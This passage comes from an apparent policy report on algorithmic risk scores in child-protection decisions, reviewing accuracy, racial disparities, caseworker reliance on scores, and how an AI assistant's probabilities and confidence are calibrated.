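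The Colorado workers knew that the relationship was uneven. But in their discussions they appear to have used only the score from 1 to 20 and never the probability, even though it was displayed.

Colorado has no published figure for a score of 18. Higher scores correspond to higher predicted probabilities, so the figure must lie between 14 and 48 percent. The 37.5 percent threshold in the earlier example falls inside that range, so the caseworker could not settle the decision from the score even if removal and serious harm were the same event. The caseworker's agency may also use a different model with different probabilities, so the assistant would need that agency's table for converting scores to probabilities to say more.

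### How accurate the predictions are

Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of a risk model with its AUC, or "area under the curve". Suppose we pick at random one child who was later removed and one who was not. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the higher score to the child who was removed. A model that assigned scores at random would get 0.5, and one that always gave the removed child the higher score would get 1.

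| Forecaster | Event | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado model | Removal within two years | 0.76 |
| Allegheny model, 2019 | Removal within two years | 0.72 |
| Danish model | Removal within four months | 0.87 |
| English pilot models | Average over several events, including new referrals, protection plans and entry into care | 0.75 |
| English social workers | Tasks similar to those of the pilots | 0.68 |

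Grimon and Mills report the first two figures. The English figures come from *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (Wilkins and Benett, 2025), which takes the figure for the pilots from an earlier evaluation and the one for social workers from Wilkins and Benett's own research. The figures measure different things, so the table does not rank the tools against each other or against social workers.

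The Danish model predicts four months ahead and uses the reason for the current referral, while the American ones predict two years ahead. The AUC also depends on the mix of children. The Danish model reached 0.90 for children with no earlier contact with the authorities and 0.83 for children with earlier contact, so the same model would get a lower AUC at a hotline that deals mainly with families already known to the authorities. Earlier contact is also the most useful information for prediction. A simpler Danish model with only seven variables still reached 0.82, and six of the seven recorded earlier referrals, support services or removals.

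The English comparison has other problems. Wilkins and Benett warn that much of the pilot models' success came from avoiding false alarms, which is easier when the event is rare, and that nobody has compared the models and social workers directly. In an earlier study by the same research group, *Can Social Workers Estimate the Likelihood of Future Actions and Events?*, Wilkins and Meindl (2023) gave 581 social workers short written referrals about 12 children. The social workers estimated the chance of events such as a child coming into care or the council holding a strategy meeting. They could not meet the family, look up its history or ask a colleague, which they would do at work.

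The AUC also does not measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster cut every probability in half, the AUC would stay the same, because the order of the children would not change. In the 2023 study, the events that social workers called more likely generally did happen more often, but the social workers overestimated the chance of almost every event. A score with a high AUC can also produce many false alarms. In the top tenth of the Danish scores, only about 18 percent of referrals led to removal within four months.

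It may be more useful to compare the model with what agencies would use instead. Before 2016, Allegheny's screeners had the same records but no formal aid. According to the county, they investigated nearly half of the cases that the model would have put at the bottom of its scale and turned away a quarter of those it would have put at the top. In California, a team led by Putnam-Hornstein compared a similar model with the points-based SDM form. Of the 7 percent of children the model rated highest, 74.9 percent entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of a same-sized group the form rated highest. This supports the federal view that models predict better than checklists, although foster care is the event such models are built to predict.

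### Race, disability and poverty

Black residents make up 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's population, but about half of all referrals involve a Black child. The ACLU calculated that the current rule for top scores would label 33 percent of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. Carnegie Mellon University researchers found a similar gap in the tool's first version. From August 2016 to May 2018, it marked 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children for a "mandatory" investigation, according to the Associated Press article *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022).

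Leaving race out of a model does not prevent this, because the other records differ by race and income. A family that relies on public services leaves more data in the county's systems than one that pays for private help. Bruce Noel, who oversees the county's call screeners, told the Associated Press that the families his office sees will therefore get higher scores than middle-class white families.

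A similar objection concerns disability, because the Allegheny data include behavioral health records, and some of the diagnoses in them are disabilities. A parent who gets treatment for depression through the county has a record that the model can use, while a parent with the same illness and a private therapist may have none. The Colorado developers excluded disability, race and ethnicity from their model. The ACLU also objects to variables that families can never change, such as an old jail record, even after a parent has recovered or reformed.

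Parents cannot easily challenge any of this, because Allegheny does not tell them their scores. Robin Frank, a lawyer who represents parents there, said the county had resisted even when a judge demanded a score, saying it did not want the number to influence the case. Erin Dalton, who runs the department, worries that parents who knew their scores might avoid services they need. Officials in Larimer County, Colorado, planned to share scores with families when they were testing their own tool.

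The county's main reply to criticism about race is that the tool does not make decisions. Dalton called the Carnegie Mellon analysis "hypothetical" because staff can overrule the score. The county also objected that the data were old, so the researchers repeated the analysis with newer data and reached many of the same conclusions. The ACLU twice asked the county to comment on its audit, but the county did not do so before publication.

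The figures from Cheng and colleagues give the reply some support. They calculated that if the county had investigated every referral with a score of 15 or more and no others, it would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Staff using the tool actually screened in 61.8 and 52.8 percent, a gap of 9 points. Before the tool, the gap had been 11.3 points. A cut-off of 15 makes the difference between the score alone and staff using the tool look larger than most other cut-offs would, but the gap was smaller with human judgment at every cut-off the team tried.

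Relying on the scores alone would widen the racial gap in investigations, but staff who use the scores may still have a smaller gap than staff who work without them.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan tested the second claim by comparing how often the county investigated Black and white families before and after it introduced the tool in August 2016. They used 79,725 referrals made between 2010 and September 2019. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and disclose interests in a data analytics company. The gap in investigation rates was 10.9 percentage points before the tool and shrank by 3.3 points afterward. Among families with scores of 18 to 20, it shrank by 6 points, about two thirds of the earlier difference.

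The racial gap in removals within three months also shrank by 1.7 points, or about half. This estimate uses referrals that the county must investigate by law as a comparison group, which helps rule out other changes in the county at the time as the cause. The result is statistically weaker than the one for screening and is significant only at the 10 percent level.

Rittenhouse and colleagues think the tool mainly added investigations of high-scoring white families whom screeners would previously have let go, so the smaller gap does not necessarily mean that fewer Black families were investigated. The effect was largest where the software sets the decision to "investigate". They also found fewer missed cases in both groups. But they counted a case as missed if the county screened out the referral and the child entered care within six months, so this result again relies on removal as a proxy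 for harm.

In the yearly figures, the overall screening gap fell sharply when the tool arrived and then partly widened again, although the fall lasted among high-scoring families. An unpublished analysis by the developers, which the county gave the Associated Press in 2022, found no statistically significant effect on the gap in investigations. The 2026 estimates are more detailed and appeared in a journal, but they stop in 2019 and cover only about three months of the tool's third version. The authors warn against assuming that the results apply elsewhere, particularly to tools with no default decision.

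Much of the remaining disagreement is about what causes the gap. If poverty and its effects put more Black children in real danger, equal rates of investigation would leave some of them unprotected. If Black families have more records because people report and investigate them more readily, a model trained on those records will reproduce that bias. Removal data can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both lead to more removals. Rittenhouse and her co-authors tried to separate them by comparing Black and white children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment. They found a gap of about 9 to 10 points before the tool was introduced and 6 to 7 points afterward, but here too they measured maltreatment by entry into care.

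The results from Allegheny give an assistant reason to avoid turning a high score directly into advice. Doing so would be close to the policy that Cheng and her co-authors simulated, in which decisions were based on the score alone and the racial gap was widest.

### What the assistant must say about a score

An assistant that repeats "18 out of 20, high risk" would mislead the caseworker, even though the quotation is accurate. When it reports a risk score, it should name the event the model predicts and the period the prediction covers, and say that this event is not the same as abuse. If the agency has published the probability behind the score, the assistant should give it, along with the number of children out of 100 for whom the event does not happen. If the agency has not published one, the assistant should say so and not present the Colorado numbers as if they applied.

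The assistant should say which child the score is for, because it may be for a brother or sister. It should list the important facts that the model did not use and point out any facts in the file that the score already includes. It should also tell the caseworker if the agency designed the score for another decision, such as screening. Some of this information will be in the model's documentation rather than the family's file, so the agency has to give the assistant access to both.

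In the invented case, supposing that the agency's model works like the Colorado one, the assistant could write:

"The 18 is a ranking of how likely a court is to order a child's removal from this household within two years. It is not the probability that a parent hurt the baby. The model did not use the fracture or the hospital letter, but it probably used the two old neglect referrals, so they should not count twice. The score may belong to an older child. The agency designed the score for screening calls. I have no figure for how many children with an 18 are later removed."

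## When caseworkers follow, correct or ignore a score

A caseworker who knows what the 18 in the invented case measures can still give it too much or too little weight. Researchers first described both mistakes in pilots, doctors and professional forecasters, and since 2020 several teams have looked for them in child protection. Their field studies all concern risk scores at the screening stage, so anyone applying the results to a language model's advice on removal has to allow for differences in both the tool and the decision.

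### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine despite available evidence that it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output and overlook the evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

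Suppose the file in the invented case showed that both old neglect referrals were about a cousin who has since moved out. If the caseworker overlooked that entry and recommended removal because of the score of 18, she would make an error of commission. If she never asked about a bone test because nothing on her screen mentioned one, she would make an error of omission. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because the file has no record of a question that nobody asked.

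Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, in which people disregard a machine's output even when it would improve the decision. It often begins when they see the machine get something wrong. If the tool scored a family 19 last month and the caseworker found no problems, she might stop looking at scores altogether. She would then lose a quick summary of a household history she may not have time to read in full.

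Appropriate reliance means giving a score as much weight as it deserves on a given question. In the invented case, the caseworker could treat the score of 18 as a reason to find out whom the old referrals concerned. She would give it no weight in judging how the bone broke, because it includes no information about the fracture.

Her final recommendation would not show which of these she had done. If she recommends removal, she may have deferred to the score, or she may have decided that an unexplained fracture in a ten-month-old was reason enough. De-Arteaga and her co-authors also warn against treating agreement with a score as trust in it. A worker can believe that a score measures family history well and still decide on other grounds. To study reliance, researchers therefore need cases in which they know the score was wrong, or similar cases in which workers had no score.

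The kind of question matters too. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to find, such as a fault in an aircraft, while most research on algorithm aversion concerns forecasts, such as sales or reoffending, where even the best predictor is often wrong. The caseworker has to diagnose why the bone broke and forecast whether the baby will be hurt at home. She could plausibly trust an assistant too much on the diagnosis and too little on the forecast, even if it covered both in the same paragraph.

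Earlier studies also found that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it. The caseworker has only one evening, but she must defend her advice to a manager and perhaps a judge.

### The Allegheny data fault

A software fault in Allegheny County's screening tool caused some database queries to return zero for families who did have a record. The fault lasted from the tool's introduction in August 2016 until February 2019, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022). Hotline screeners did not know about it. Most of the scores they saw were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low.

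The county later recalculated the scores with the right inputs, so researchers could compare the scores screeners saw with the ones they should have seen. Deliberately showing screeners wrong scores as an experiment would have been unethical. A "correct" score is the one the model would have produced from accurate records, and it may still have been too high or too low for the danger the child faced.

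De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. At the time, the software labelled the highest removal scores "mandatory screen-in", and only a supervisor could override that label.

The tool changed which families screeners chose to investigate. Among referrals whose correct score qualified them for the label, the share they screened in rose from 58 percent before the tool to 71 percent afterwards, while the share of all referrals they screened in stayed at about 45 percent.

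But screeners did not always follow the software. They screened in 66 percent of the referrals that carried the mandatory label, and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and around 30 percent of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the screened-in referrals whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest in that range.

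De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest several reasons. Screeners heard the call themselves and could still open the original records, which showed the correct history. Many had learned the job before the tool existed. The tool also gave them a score with no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, but it might also have made screeners think they did not need to check the records.

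### How much the screeners really corrected

The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, later reanalysed the fault with regression models in a follow-up also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They point out that the fault did not affect families at random. Families with more history had more entries that could wrongly turn into zeros, so the cases scored too low may have been more dangerous to begin with.

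The regressions support this. Among cases with the same correct score, underscored cases had about 1.7 times the odds of being screened in compared with correctly scored cases. Once screened in, they had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an earlier case reopened. Screeners were therefore responding to real signs of risk that even the correct score did not fully capture.

The screeners may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. A screener who ignored the score and decided from the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern. Outside the cases that qualified for the mandatory label, Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change in how closely decisions tracked the correct score after the tool arrived. In the middle of the scale, screeners may have avoided the tool's errors mainly by paying little attention to its scores.

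There is much less evidence on wrongly high scores. The follow-up found only 41 cases that carried the mandatory label by mistake, so a percentage based on them has a margin of error of about 15 points. If the earlier figure of 57 percent is based on a similar number of cases, it is not clearly different from 66 percent.

Screeners also investigated these 41 cases more often than unlabelled cases that did not qualify for the label, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance, but together they are weak evidence of errors of commission. The screeners may therefore have resisted the label in some cases and followed it in others.

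The Allegheny results are good evidence that trained workers can avoid errors of omission when the facts missing from the score are in records they can open. They don't show that workers notice facts that are also missing from the records. In the invented case, nobody has tested the baby for bone disease, so a caseworker who read the whole file would find no result that contradicts the score and would have to know that such a test exists.

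### Experienced and newer workers

De-Arteaga and her co-authors wondered whether people hired after the tool arrived would be as good as earlier staff at working around its errors. Cheng and Chouldechova compared screeners in Allegheny using referrals from December 2016 to the end of 2019. Senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and at least 300 after. Junior screeners had started after it arrived and had handled at least 300. A third group worked only occasionally.

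Less experienced screeners made decisions closer to the displayed scores. Senior screeners investigated more referrals than the others, even when the scores and case details were similar. But Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for the faulty scores.

Caseworkers who stay close to a score may be relying on it too much, or they may be using it well. Senior screeners may have known things that the model did not account for, or they may have been too quick to investigate. People who stay in a stressful job for years probably also differ from new recruits in ways unrelated to the tool. Still, child protection agencies lose staff quickly, so a few years after introducing a tool, an agency may have few people left who have worked without it.

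### Better decisions without following the score

The strongest evidence that a score can help children comes from the Colorado trial by Grimon and Mills. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about six workers met each weekday morning to decide which referrals to investigate. They could see each child's risk score for a randomly chosen set of households, but not for the others. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children.

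The teams could ignore the tool, but they wrote down the scores in at least 73 percent of the cases where they had them. Children whose scores were available went on to have 29 percent fewer hospital visits for injuries than children in the control group, a reduction of 0.06 visits per child from an average of 0.21. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 6 to 51 percent based on its standard error.

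The hospital result comes from the 3,431 children referred in the first year, because those referred later had too little time for injuries to show up. Grimon and Mills disclose that they chose this subsample after registering their study plan, which gave them some freedom to pick a favourable one. The main results hold up in the full sample. Two of the tool's developers led the research programme that included the trial, but the hospital records came from outside the child protection system.

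With the tool, teams seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They investigated about 30 percent of referrals with or without it, and it hardly changed how often they investigated children with a given score. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6 percent when it had not.

Grimon and Mills looked for a reason in the teams' discussion notes. When the score was available, teams more often mentioned siblings, custody, and whether a problem was new or old. Grimon and Mills suggest that the tool made it easier to piece together a family's history, so teams could focus more on what the caller had reported, which the score does not include.

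The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the fall in injuries. Mentions of siblings and custody rose by only 4 percentage points, as did mentions of time, and one of the two increases narrowly missed the usual level of statistical significance. Two more open-ended analyses of the notes found no pattern. Grimon and Mills also cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have prompted a more careful discussion.

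They also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even with assumptions that favoured the algorithm, its results were no better than those of teams that had the score and decided for themselves. The difference was too small to be statistically reliable, but the estimate does not support making workers follow the score more closely.

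### Two changed decisions in Douglas County

Researchers rarely hear how workers talk about a score. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses video recordings of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The teams discussed 207 referrals and spent about 12 minutes on each. Only some of the teams could see scores, and only after finishing their first discussion.

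The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision, both times towards more intervention. In one, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker urged the others to reconsider because nobody could rule out that someone had caused the child's cuts. In the other, the team had decided against a new investigation of alleged sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, a worker alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed merging the two referrals.

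Teams usually ignored scores in the middle of the range. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which would have explained the 12. But the workers discussed only the score, as in the county that Grimon and Mills studied.

When a score differed from the team's view, workers usually explained it away. One worker guessed that a family would score 8, learned that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8". Some explanations were sound. Workers noted, for example, that the model had no data on a child's injury in the current report. Others were wrong. One worker attributed a low score to a single drink-driving charge, although the model did not use parents' criminal records.

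Eiermann and colleagues saw teams question a score and consider the tool's limits only when the score disagreed with their decision. A low score for a family with no recorded history deserves the same doubt whether or not the team already wants to screen the family out.

The researchers found no resistance to the tool on principle, so this was not simple algorithm aversion. The teams had just read many of the records that the score summarised, and a score that adds little to what people already know should rarely change their minds. The recordings come from a single county soon after it introduced the tool, and the workers knew that researchers were watching.

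The recordings were part of a larger randomised trial that Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published in 2025. Eiermann and his co-authors report that teams with scores in the trial were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They suggest that workers may fear missing a child in danger more than making an unnecessary visit. The two reversals on the recordings fit this pattern.

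### An effect that faded

A large county in the western United States gave its teams a similar tool in December 2021. For technical reasons, teams could see scores at morning meetings but not at afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to estimate the tool's effect. Their data include about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each for one child in one referral, but the main regressions use only 6,845.

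Teams with access to the tool investigated fewer low-risk families and more often sent them to a less formal assessment. They did not investigate more high-risk families. The effects were modest and shrank over time, even though teams consulted the tool increasingly often.

Haim and Vaithianathan offer several explanations. Workers may have learned from the tool, begun to disregard it, or noticed that its predictions were getting worse. If they had learned from it, they would have applied those lessons in the afternoon meetings too, and the difference between the sessions would have shrunk even though the tool was still helping. Grimon and Mills looked for this kind of learning in the Colorado trial and found none.

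The display may also have influenced decisions. The tool showed a colour and a risk category next to each score. Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just above and just below the line between orange and red, where the underlying risk was almost the same, and found that those in red were more likely to get a formal investigation. They found no such jump at most of the other boundaries, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

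This study deserves less weight than the randomised trials because morning and afternoon meetings dealt with somewhat different referrals and the time records were unreliable. Haim and Vaithianathan describe their method as difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time, but elsewhere they write that the poor records made that method impossible. Vaithianathan also led the team that built the Allegheny tool.

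One proposal is for agencies to investigate every high-scoring referral unless the team gives reasons not to. Grimon and Mills estimate that investigating every child with a score of 20 would have raised the number of investigations in the county they studied by a fifth, with little further reduction in harm. Teams that could see the scores were already finding most of the high-scoring children who needed a visit. But the racial gap in Allegheny narrowed most where the software set the decision to "investigate" by default, so a default can have benefits that injury figures don't measure.

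### Why the results differ

| Study | How workers saw the score | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | One screener, with a label that only a supervisor could override | More high-scoring referrals investigated, but screeners often departed from wrong scores |
| Grimon and Mills | A team, after hearing the allegation, with no recommendation | Fewer injuries, though decisions followed the score no more closely |
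| Eiermann and colleagues | A team, after its first discussion, with no recommendation | Two decisions changed |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | A team, at morning meetings only, with a colour and a risk category | Fewer low-risk referrals investigated, with a fading effect |

The findings differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Eiermann and his co-authors counted decisions that a team reversed after seeing the score. Grimon and Mills measured what happened to the children, so their results would also include the effect of better discussions that didn't lead to a reversal. For example, a score could prompt a team to ask about a younger sister and make the right decision the first time. That was less likely in Douglas County, because the team had already discussed the case when the score appeared.

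The two Colorado trials also assigned scores differently. Fitzpatrick and her colleagues randomised teams and days, so a family might get a score on one referral and none on the next. Grimon and Mills kept each household in the same group throughout, which makes it easier to detect effects that build up over several referrals.

The software probably mattered as well. In Allegheny, a screener who wanted to close a high-scoring referral had to persuade a supervisor to approve it, and decisions on the highest-scoring referrals clearly changed. The Colorado tools required no such approval, and teams there changed their decisions little or not at all to match the score.

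Workers also differed in how well they understood the tool. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, workers had helped to design the tool and knew what it left out. In Douglas County, workers had three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials or did not know what the scores meant. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

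### From a number to written advice

Screeners in Allegheny seem to have avoided the effects of faulty scores because they heard the calls and opened the records themselves. This is the safeguard an assistant is most likely to weaken, since a caseworker may use one to avoid reading the whole file. If the assistant's summary left out a line in the hospital letter, she would have no other source in front of her to check it against. The assistant should name the document behind each fact that its advice depends on, and the caseworker should open those documents before she recommends removal.

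She would also lose a good reason to doubt the advice. Workers in Douglas County dismissed scores because the model did not use information from the current report, but the assistant in the invented case can read the hospital letter and the caseworker's own notes. She would probably defer to it more than to a number, and be right to do so in many cases. Eiermann and his co-authors leave open how workers will respond to AI that reads case narratives, and the studies of risk scores cannot show this.

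Unlike a score, written advice also comes with reasons that the caseworker can check. But if she repeats those reasons to her manager as her own judgement, the manager may count the AI's opinion twice. If the manager reads the same AI summary instead of the file, he or she will miss whatever the summary left out. At least one person who reviews a proposed removal should work from the original documents.

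The assistant should name the main gap in the evidence even when it agrees with the caseworker. Teams in Douglas County examined the tool's weaknesses only when it disagreed with them. If the caseworker already favours removal and the assistant supports her, both may overlook the missing bone test.

In the Colorado trial, the score may have helped because workers knew what it left out and turned their attention there. A fluent page about the fracture, the referrals and the parents can be mistaken for a full account of the family more easily than a number can, so to get the same benefit, the assistant would have to state plainly what it has not seen. Small print would probably not be enough, since workers in two counties ignored a probability displayed right beside the score.

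After a wrong screening decision, another call may bring the family back to the agency's attention, but a wrong decision about removal may be permanent. Errors that an agency might tolerate in a screening tool could be unacceptable in removal decisions, so good results at the hotline are not enough to justify using an assistant for removals.

Agencies should also expect reliance to change. In the western county, workers used the tool more as its measured effect shrank, so usage figures alone would have been misleading. New caseworkers may depend on an assistant before they learn to read a medical file without one. An agency could have them work through some cases unaided, then compare their notes with the assistant's. Nobody has tested this in child protection, but it would give newer workers some of the practice that Allegheny's senior screeners had before they had the tool.

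## How the assistant should express uncertainty

When the caseworker in the invented case asks whether the baby would be safe at home, the assistant cannot know. She needs to know exactly what is uncertain and whether anyone can find out before tomorrow. "I'm not certain" is true of nearly every question in child protection and gives her nothing to do in the meantime.

### Four uncertainties in one question

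How the thigh bone broke is a question about the past. An adult may have broken it, or the cause may have been a bone disease or an accident that nobody saw. A blood test or a second reading of the X-rays could bring the caseworker closer to the answer.

Nobody can know tonight whether the baby will be hurt at home. Even a confession would not settle it, because the parent might move out, get help or do it again. Good records of similar families can improve the forecast.

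Predicting what removal or a safety plan would do is even harder, because the caseworker has to compare two possible outcomes and will see only one of them. The American studies of borderline removals conflict, and how well a safety plan works depends on the person who supervises it.

The assistant may also have misread the hospital letter, or it may know too little about infant fractures to notice that a test is missing. The caseworker can reduce this uncertainty by reading the letter herself or calling a paediatrician, even if she learns nothing new about the family.

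Suppose the assistant answers, "I am 70 percent confident that the baby is at risk." The 70 could be the probability that someone broke the bone, the probability of another injury, or the share of such answers that the assistant gets right. "At risk" is unclear too. *Using risk factor statistics in decision-making*, an article on social work, distinguishes how serious a harm would be from how likely it is, but people use "high risk" for both.

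Even a clearly labelled figure can leave out the most important information. In the earlier example, the probability of serious harm was 0.30. Suppose there is an even chance that someone injured the baby, and that the probability of further serious harm is 0.55 if someone did and 0.05 if nobody did. The overall probability is then (0.5 × 0.55) + (0.5 × 0.05) = 0.30. That is below the decision threshold of 0.375, so based on this figure alone, the baby should stay at home. But once the caseworker learns the cause, the probability will be either well above the threshold or far below it.

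In another family, the probability might be 0.30 regardless of what caused the fracture, so finding the cause would not help with this decision. An assistant that reported only "30 percent" would make the two families look the same.

### Calibration and the Brier score

When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent chance, they happen 70 percent of the time. Nobody can judge calibration from a single forecast. If the assistant puts the chance of harm to a baby at 30 percent and the baby is then harmed, the forecast may still have been sound. An agency needs many forecasts of the same kind and a record of how each one turned out.

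The Brier score is a common way to grade a set of forecasts. For each forecast, we take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose an event happens 60 percent of the time. A forecaster who always says 0.9 scores 0.01 when it happens and 0.81 when it does not, for an average of (0.6 × 0.01) + (0.4 × 0.81) = 0.33. A forecaster who always says 0.6 averages (0.6 × 0.16) + (0.4 × 0.36) = 0.24. No other constant forecast gives a lower average, so exaggeration never improves the expected score, and developers can use the score as a reward in training as well as a test.

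More generally, if an event happens with frequency *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected score is:

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong figure, which is 0.09 for the forecaster who says 0.9. The second term, here 0.24, remains even when the figure is right, because the event itself is uncertain, so Brier scores from different sets of questions can't be compared. An assistant that forecast child deaths could get an excellent score by always answering close to zero, even though it would never warn anyone.

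### One family and its group

Calibration is a property of many forecasts together, so a calibrated figure can mislead about a particular child. Imagine 100 babies with unexplained fractures. Someone injured 50 of them, and those 50 again have a 55 percent risk of further serious harm at home, while the other 50 have a 5 percent risk. About 30 of the 100 will be seriously harmed. An assistant that says "30 percent" about every baby is perfectly calibrated, although none of the babies has a 30 percent risk. An assistant that could distinguish the two groups and gave each its own risk would also be calibrated, but it would have a better Brier score, 0.15 instead of 0.21.

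Every family also belongs to many groups. The baby in the invented case belongs both to the group of ten-month-olds with a broken thigh bone and to the group of children in households with two old neglect referrals. Each group has its own rate of harm, and no rule determines which one to use. Children in a narrower group resemble the baby more closely, but there are fewer of them, so the group's rate is less reliable. In the Webster case, the narrower group would have been children living on soya milk.

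When the assistant quotes a frequency, it should therefore name the group and the most important way in which this family differs from it.

### Words, percentages, frequencies and ranges

Ejrnæs and Moesby-Jensen (2021), in *Social workers' risk assessment in child protection*, gave 57 Danish social workers an invented case about two children whose father had killed himself, and asked how great the risk was that each child would suffer problems as a result. The answers varied widely, in words and in percentages. The words did not closely match the percentages, so a colleague who read only the word could not have worked out the percentage. Social workers who rated the risk high, medium or low had all considered both risk factors and protective factors, so one-sided reading does not seem to explain the disagreement.

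The Danish study used one case and a small sample, but other research on verbal probabilities is consistent with its findings. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected the numerical meanings of 115 expressions from older psychology studies, with an average of 336 ratings for each. People rated "toss-up" at 0.50 and "definite" at 0.99. The language models tested, including GPT-4o, often used words differently from people. They tended to attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do, so a caseworker could read the word as a weaker claim than the model's usage implies.

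A percentage can be compared with a threshold and checked afterwards. But "a 30 percent risk" means little unless the assistant specifies the event and the time period. A percentage on the screen may also go unused, as it did in Colorado.

A natural frequency is a count out of a stated number of cases, such as "14 of 100 children with this score", which lets the reader see the other 86 as well. It is especially useful for test results. Suppose the imaginary test from the earlier example, which is right nine times in ten, is given to 100 babies, 30 of whom would be harmed at home. The test gives a bad result for 27 of those 30 and, wrongly, for 7 of the 70 who would be safe. So 34 babies get a bad result, and 27 of them, or 79 percent, would be harmed. A caseworker who hears only that the test is "90 percent accurate" may think a bad result means a 90 percent chance of harm.

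A range such as "20 to 45 percent" shows how rough an estimate is. In the invented case, this range would contain the threshold of 37.5 percent, so the caseworker could see that the estimate does not settle the decision. But the assistant has to explain where the two ends come from, because a range from a published study deserves more weight than one it has guessed.

Language models are much worse at describing how firm an estimate is than at describing the probability itself. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on simulated predictions about events such as floods and cancer. Each model picked one phrase for how likely the event was and another for how certain the prediction was. A score from 0 to 1 measured how well the phrases followed the underlying numbers. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine, scored 0.96 for likelihood and only 0.37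 for certainty. All the models used phrases such as "somewhat certain" whether the prediction was firm or shaky.

Giving the models the summary statistics did not help. A different measure of spread raised GPT-5.4's certainty score to 0.57, still far below its likelihood score. Some of the models' caution may have been reasonable, since the scoring penalised them for avoiding extreme phrases. Still, an assistant should not rely on an adjective to convey how firm its estimate is. It can instead say why the estimate is uncertain, for example that the figure comes from another county and from families with older children.

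### How well models judge their own accuracy

In most calibration tests, a model gives an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is right. These tests measure how well the model's confidence in its own answers matches their accuracy, which is only indirect evidence of how well it would forecast a family's future.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions. The models were overconfident on average, mostly on the hard questions, and underconfident on the easy ones. In one set, the researchers gave the model a person's sex and current age, and the model guessed the age at death and gave the probability that its guess would be within a certain number of years. The researchers then compared those probabilities with official US life tables.

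In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) set a much harder task. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each problem and then tried to solve it.

| Task | Average stated probability | How often it was right |
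|---|---|---|
| All question sets, 11 models | 88% | 79% |
| Age at death, within 1 year of the guess | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Age at death, within 20 years of the guess | 80.5% | 92.0% |
| Solving an open mathematical problem, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

The model solved nine of 87 open problems, a remarkable result, but it had in effect predicted that it would solve about 54. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would have scored by saying 50 percent every time. The model chose the problems it rated most promising, which probably widened the gap because such a list will include many that it overrated.

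The model's stated percentages were far too high, but it solved a larger share of the problems it was more confident about. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75 percent or more, and five of the other 70. If this carries over to casework, which nobody has tested, an assistant's confidence could help a caseworker decide which of its claims to check first, even when its percentages are far too high.

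Some models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random and always stating 25 percent confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than random guessing, and the worst of them, at 0.367, was one of the newer models.

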